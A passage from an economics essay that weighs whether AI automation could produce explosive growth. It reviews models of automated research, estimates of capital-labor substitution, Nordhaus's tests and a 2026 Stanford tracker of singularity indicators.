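The argument above concerns goods production. As the first section noted, fully automated research can cause a finite-time singularity even if σ in goods production is not above one. Aghion and colleagues show that with Cobb-Douglas production, even partial automation of goods and research can be enough to cause one.

Let output be Y = T × K^α × L^(1−α), where T is general productivity and α is the share of goods tasks that machines do, which is also capital's share of income. With a fixed number of human researchers, let the growth rate of T be proportional to

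K^ξ / T^β

Here ξ is the share of research tasks that machines do, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as productivity rises.

Now suppose T rises by 1%. Output rises, and some of it becomes new capital, which raises output again. By the time this process has finished, capital has risen by about 1/(1 − α) percent. Machine research has therefore risen by ξ/(1 − α) percent, while the difficulty of finding ideas has risen by β percent. Research speeds up if the first number is larger:

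ξ/(1 − α) > β

Each improvement then brings the next one sooner, which produces the singularity. (Trammell later found an error in the original proof and supplied a correct one. The condition still stands.)

Evidence on past research suggests that this condition is hard to meet. Jones and Tonetti use a β of 3 in their model, based on an estimate from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling productivity makes the next percentage gain eight times as hard. With α at a third, automating research alone would not be enough, because even full automation gives 1/(2/3) = 1.5, half of what the condition requires. But if machines did three quarters of goods tasks and four fifths of research tasks, the left side would be 3.2 and growth would explode.

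AI might also change β. If ideas have become harder to find because researchers must learn so much before they can contribute, AI that learns quickly could avoid the problem. If the cause is that earlier researchers found the easy ideas first, AI would be better at fishing for the remaining ideas, but "it would not change what is in the pond", as Aghion and colleagues put it.

A single β for the whole economy also leaves out how progress in one field helps another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network of sectors, where better software can speed up research on chips and better chips can speed up research on software. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their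 simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

The small share outside software can matter this much because the calculation combines tasks in Cobb-Douglas form. If machines do 5% of research tasks, a millionfold increase in machine work doubles research output, and each further millionfold increase doubles it again, without limit. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5 instead, automating the same 5% could never raise research output by more than 11%, however many machines did the work. Automating a fixed share of tasks would then give a one-time gain, and human researchers would remain the bottleneck.

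Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough, but it would have to advance far faster than it has historically. At a task elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining research tasks each year is equivalent to raising the number of researchers by 2% a year. With β at 3, the model of Aghion and colleagues implies that this would add only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

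## What estimates and economic data show

Economists have published thousands of estimates of σ but have not settled whether it is above or below one. The best-known estimates above one come from research into why labor's share of income has fallen since the 1980s.

### Estimates above one

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) estimates σ from differences between countries. Computers and other investment goods have become cheaper almost everywhere, but by different amounts. If σ is above one, labor's share should fall most where the prices of these goods have fallen most. Karabarbounis and Neiman found this pattern in data from 59 countries and put σ at about 1.25. Worldwide, the price of investment goods had fallen by about 25% relative to consumer goods. At σ = 1.25, a fall of that size lowers a labor share of 65% to about 62.4%, which accounts for roughly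 half of the five-point decline they wanted to explain.

*Capital Is Back* (Piketty and Zucman, 2014) found that wealth in the eight largest rich economies rose from two or three years of national income in 1970 to between four and six in 2010. If σ were one, the return on wealth would have fallen in proportion, leaving capital's share unchanged. The share rose instead, which suggests a σ above one, and Piketty's own book gave a range of 1.3 to 1.6. His prediction of growing inequality relied on that range, because it meant the rich could keep accumulating wealth without driving down their returns very much.

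### Estimates below one

Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, objected that Piketty's argument concerns income after depreciation, while most estimates of σ concern output before depreciation. The two elasticities are related by a simple formula:

net σ = gross σ × (capital's share of net income / capital's share of gross income)

In the example economy from the first section, capital earns 35% of gross output, and depreciation uses up 15%. The remaining 85% is net income, and capital owners keep 20 points of that, or about 24%. Net σ is then about two thirds of gross σ. Karabarbounis and Neiman's gross estimate of 1.25 therefore implies a net σ of 0.84, and gross σ would have to exceed about 1.5 for net σ to exceed one.

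This is a serious problem for Piketty's account of the past, but it matters less for explosive growth, because the growth condition uses gross σ and subtracts depreciation separately. If machines keep getting more productive, depreciation also takes up a shrinking share of output, and the gap between gross and net σ closes.

Rognlie also objects that wealth can rise without any increase in productive capital. If the price of land doubles, landowners are wealthier, but workers have no more equipment than before. He found that the whole increase in capital's net share in large rich economies since 1948 came from housing, and rising house prices seem to be weak evidence that machines can replace workers. In the rest of the economy, capital's share fell until the 1970s and then recovered.

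Studies of individual businesses also tend to give low values. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compared US manufacturing plants in places with different wages to measure how much more capital they used where labor was expensive. They then added the effect of customers switching between plants, since higher wages raise prices most at the plants that rely most on labor. They estimated σ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole.

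*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert et al., 2022), the broadest review, covers 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average estimate is 0.9, but Gechert and colleagues attribute much of this to publication bias. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so researchers tend to discard estimates that come out too low by chance and keep those that come out too high. The average falls to 0.3 after correcting for this bias, for reliance on cross-country data, and for omitting the equation that links the return on capital to its marginal product. Publication bias accounts for at least half of the drop. The correction for cross-country data is directly relevant to Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate, which depends on such data.

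The evidence therefore favors a σ below one for the capital that businesses have used so far. The exact value is less certain, because the review's 0.3 depends on which methods one considers best, and manufacturing now employs a small part of the workforce.

### Why the estimates disagree

The main difficulty is telling substitution apart from technical change. Suppose capital per worker doubles over 40 years while capital's share of income rises from 35% to 40%. If technology has favored neither input, the income formula in the first section implies a σ of about 1.4. But a σ of 0.5 also fits these data if labor-augmenting technology (B) has grown about 2.3% a year faster than capital-augmenting technology (A). Nobody observes A or B directly. A gap of that size is not implausible, since automation can have the same effect as labor-augmenting progress.

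Technology can also favor one kind of capital. Goraya's *The Rise of Intangible Capital and the Macroeconomic Implications* documents a shift in US production over three decades toward software and other intangible capital, and his model suggests that it changed how income divides between capital and labor. A researcher who ignored this shift could mistake its effects for easy substitution between capital and labor. Comparing plants in the same year, as Oberfield and Raval did, avoids part of the problem, because many technological changes reach all plants at about the same time.

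National data on total capital and labor also show only a mixture of two elasticities, one for substitution within tasks and one for substitution between them. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dance video, which needs both dancing and code to broadcast the performance. A producer may be able to replace every programmer with software, but extra code cannot make up for missing dancers. If machines and people were perfect substitutes within every task, the estimated σ would be the elasticity between tasks, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues.

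σ can therefore be low even if machines completely replace people in the tasks they take over. The estimates support Jones and Tonetti's weak-links argument as long as some tasks still need people, but they are little help in predicting how many tasks machines will eventually be able to do.

### Software and AI capital

Bontadini and colleagues also estimated elasticities for the kinds of capital closest to AI. Their April 2026 draft uses data on nine industries in 12 countries, for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019, to relate changes in each input's share of costs to changes in input prices. It allows for technical change that favors particular inputs.

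| Inputs compared | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| All capital and labor | 0.54 |
| Computers, communications equipment and software, against all other inputs | 0.82 |
| Software alone, against all other inputs | 0.39 |

When a business uses several inputs, a change in the price of one can alter its use of all the others. Bontadini and colleagues therefore also calculated Morishima elasticities, which account for these adjustments when measuring how the ratio of two inputs changes. All were below one, and the elasticity between computing and labor was 0.59 when the price of computing changed. If computing becomes 10% cheaper, businesses use about 6% more of it relative to labor, so they spend less on computing relative to labor.

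In a simulation where computing prices fall by 10% a year, computing's share of costs falls to zero within 30 years and labor's share rises. The shares move in these directions because the elasticities are low, but computing's share reaches zero only because the method subtracts about the same amount from it each year. In a CES economy, the share would approach zero but never reach it.

By contrast, Nordhaus's own review of the evidence suggested an elasticity above one between information capital and other inputs, though perhaps not for equipment since 2000. The disagreement matters because growth in his model depends on this elasticity, not on the usual σ between all capital and labor.

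The newer estimates have several weaknesses as a guide to AI. They stop in 2019 and leave out the information and communication industry, where much of the software is made. Computing prices in the data fell by only 0.6% a year in the later period, while Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price of AI services, adjusted for capability, fell by 38.5% a year between March 2023 and March 2026. Their estimate uses a small and noisy sample of 19 releases of leading AI models. National accounts also tend to treat payments for cloud computing as everyday purchases rather than as the use of capital. Bontadini and colleagues expect these errors to make estimated elasticities too low.

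The share of US business income going to software and related research has risen sharply since 2017. Prices for this capital were falling at the time, so an elasticity above one could explain the rise, but so could technical change that favors software. Much of the rise is in the industries that make software, which are only about 6% of the nonfarm economy. In other industries, digital capital's share has risen modestly, and somewhat more if payments for cloud services count as income from capital.

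Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, notes that for decades purchases of computation have grown roughly in proportion to the fall in its price, so information technology's share of the economy has stayed about the same. This reflects an elasticity of demand, not σ, but it suggests that enormous improvements in computing can leave spending patterns nearly unchanged.

### Nordhaus's six tests

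Because σ is hard to measure, Nordhaus also looked for other signs his model predicts. The table gives his 2017 results for the United States.

| Sign of approaching explosive growth | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ above one | Close to one, and not reliably distinguishable from it | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising capital share | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
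| Capital stock growing ever faster relative to output | Slow fall in the ratio since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, especially software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Rapid productivity growth that official figures miss | No broad acceleration in industries outside information technology | Negative |

The last test addresses the complaint that statisticians underestimate progress in computing. If businesses were getting much better computers than the official figures show, the industries that use them would have unexplained productivity gains.

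The dates come from extending past trends in a straight line. At the recent rate of increase, the US capital share would reach 80%, the threshold for 20% growth in Nordhaus's simulation, in about 2100, give or take 20 years. This is a rough guide at best, because effective capital grows faster and faster in the model, which a straight line leaves out. On the other hand, Nordhaus notes that housing and measurement errors may explain much of the rise so far, in which case the trend is weak evidence that machines are replacing people.

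Nordhaus kept essentially the same six tests in the version he published in 2021 and again concluded that a singularity was not near.

### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) revises these tests. The lab, whose team includes Trammell, keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital, and adds output growth, interest rates, energy use and capital's share along supply chains. It leaves out σ because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, a judgment that the disputes above seem to justify.

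| Evidence of a transformation, July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labor productivity and total factor productivity; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; primary energy use |

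The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence overall. Only the interest rate grade, previously neutral, has changed since the lab's June version.

To grade an indicator, the lab estimates the range of values it would probably have taken if its trend had stopped in 2010. A recent value in the top 20% of that range counts as mild evidence, and one in the top 5% counts as strong. An indicator can therefore get a high grade by continuing a trend from before 2010, as both of the strong ones have. Even if all 12 trends had stopped in 2010, two or three indicators would probably be in the top 20% by chance. Six are, which is more than expected, but three of them measure the makeup of the capital stock and are not independent of each other.

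#### Capital relative to output

Nordhaus expected the capital stock to grow faster and faster relative to output. The lab thinks this could happen at first, if businesses accumulate machines before those machines replace many people. It expects the ratio of capital to output to fall later, because each unit of capital will produce more and more output.

Part of this disagreement comes from the units used to measure capital. In Nordhaus's model, output approaches c·A·K, so if A grows by 10% a year, K/Y eventually falls by 10% a year. But Nordhaus measures capital in efficiency units, so a machine that is twice as good counts as two. Measured this way, the ratio is AK/Y, which rises and then levels off at 1/c. In the earlier example with σ = 2, it rises from 1 to about 8. The lab had good reason to drop the test, because the measured capital-output ratio could rise or fall during explosive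 growth, depending on the stage of the transition and how statisticians adjust for quality.

#### Capital's share along a supply chain

A factory can run without workers and still depend on people who make its parts. The lab therefore measures the share of spending on a product that goes to capital across all stages of production. Suppose a computer costs $100. The manufacturer spends $60 on chips, pays its workers $16 and keeps $24 as income from capital. If the chipmaker and its suppliers pay $12 of the $60 to workers and $48 to owners of capital, capital receives $72 in all. The supply-chain share is 72%, while capital's share of the value added by the manufacturer alone is 60% ($24 of the $40).

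A share of 100% would mean that machines could make the product, and everything needed to make it, without paid human work. The lab tracks this share for electronics and the highest share in any industry. The electronics share is flat or slightly down, and the highest share is below its peak from earlier this century. This measure could show a change that the national capital share might not, as in Trammell and Korinek's economy where machines build machines but labor's share of consumer spending stays constant.

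The capital share can still mislead because income from capital usually includes profits. A chipmaker with few competitors may have a high capital share even if it needs many workers. A rising share would be more convincing if the amount of labor needed per unit of output were also falling.

### Would a transition show up in time?

Past data may reveal little about σ if AI changes it. In Trammell and Korinek's robot model, for example, σ is one until robots become worth building, and substitution is perfect after that. Even a century of perfect data from the earlier period would not reveal the change. Bontadini and colleagues accept a version of this objection, noting that AI could change how businesses combine tasks, as online shopping changed retail, and that the elasticities they estimated could then rise above one.

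The objection applies to high estimates as well as low ones. Even if Piketty had been right that σ was 1.5 in the twentieth century, that would not have shown that AI could replace the remaining workers. Trammell and Patel's forecast requires easy substitution only in the future, so Rognlie's criticism of Piketty does not refute it, but Piketty's data do not support it either.

Other indicators are worth tracking because a large change in σ should have visible effects, whatever its cause. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, US growth reaches 15% a year, and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. If that took four years, labor's share would fall about eight times as fast as capital's share rose in Nordhaus's data after 2000. Changes this large would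 be noticeable without an estimate of σ. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, which would be difficult to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The indicators differ in how much warning they could give, so a mild reading on any one of them is weak evidence about whether a transition is coming. In the robot model, capital's share stays constant until robots become worth building, so it would change only after a transition had begun. Supply-chain shares could move sooner if businesses automate the production of machines first. Interest rates could move before either, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and want a higher return when they do. But that requires savers to see the change coming, and rates also rise for unrelated reasons, such as government borrowing.

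AI's effects may show up late in productivity data. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on overall US productivity still appears small and that a recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most businesses use AI lightly or not at all. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, report productivity growth near its historical average despite surging investment in AI. In their model, measured productivity falls at first because businesses divert resources from production to adopting the new technology, and gains appear as adoption proceeds. Ordinary productivity growth is therefore consistent with both the early stage of a transition and no coming transition.

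The readings so far make it unlikely that explosive growth is already well underway in the United States, but they are much less useful for predicting whether it will happen later. Decades of neutral readings would be consistent with Jones and Tonetti's main projection whether or not full automation eventually happens.
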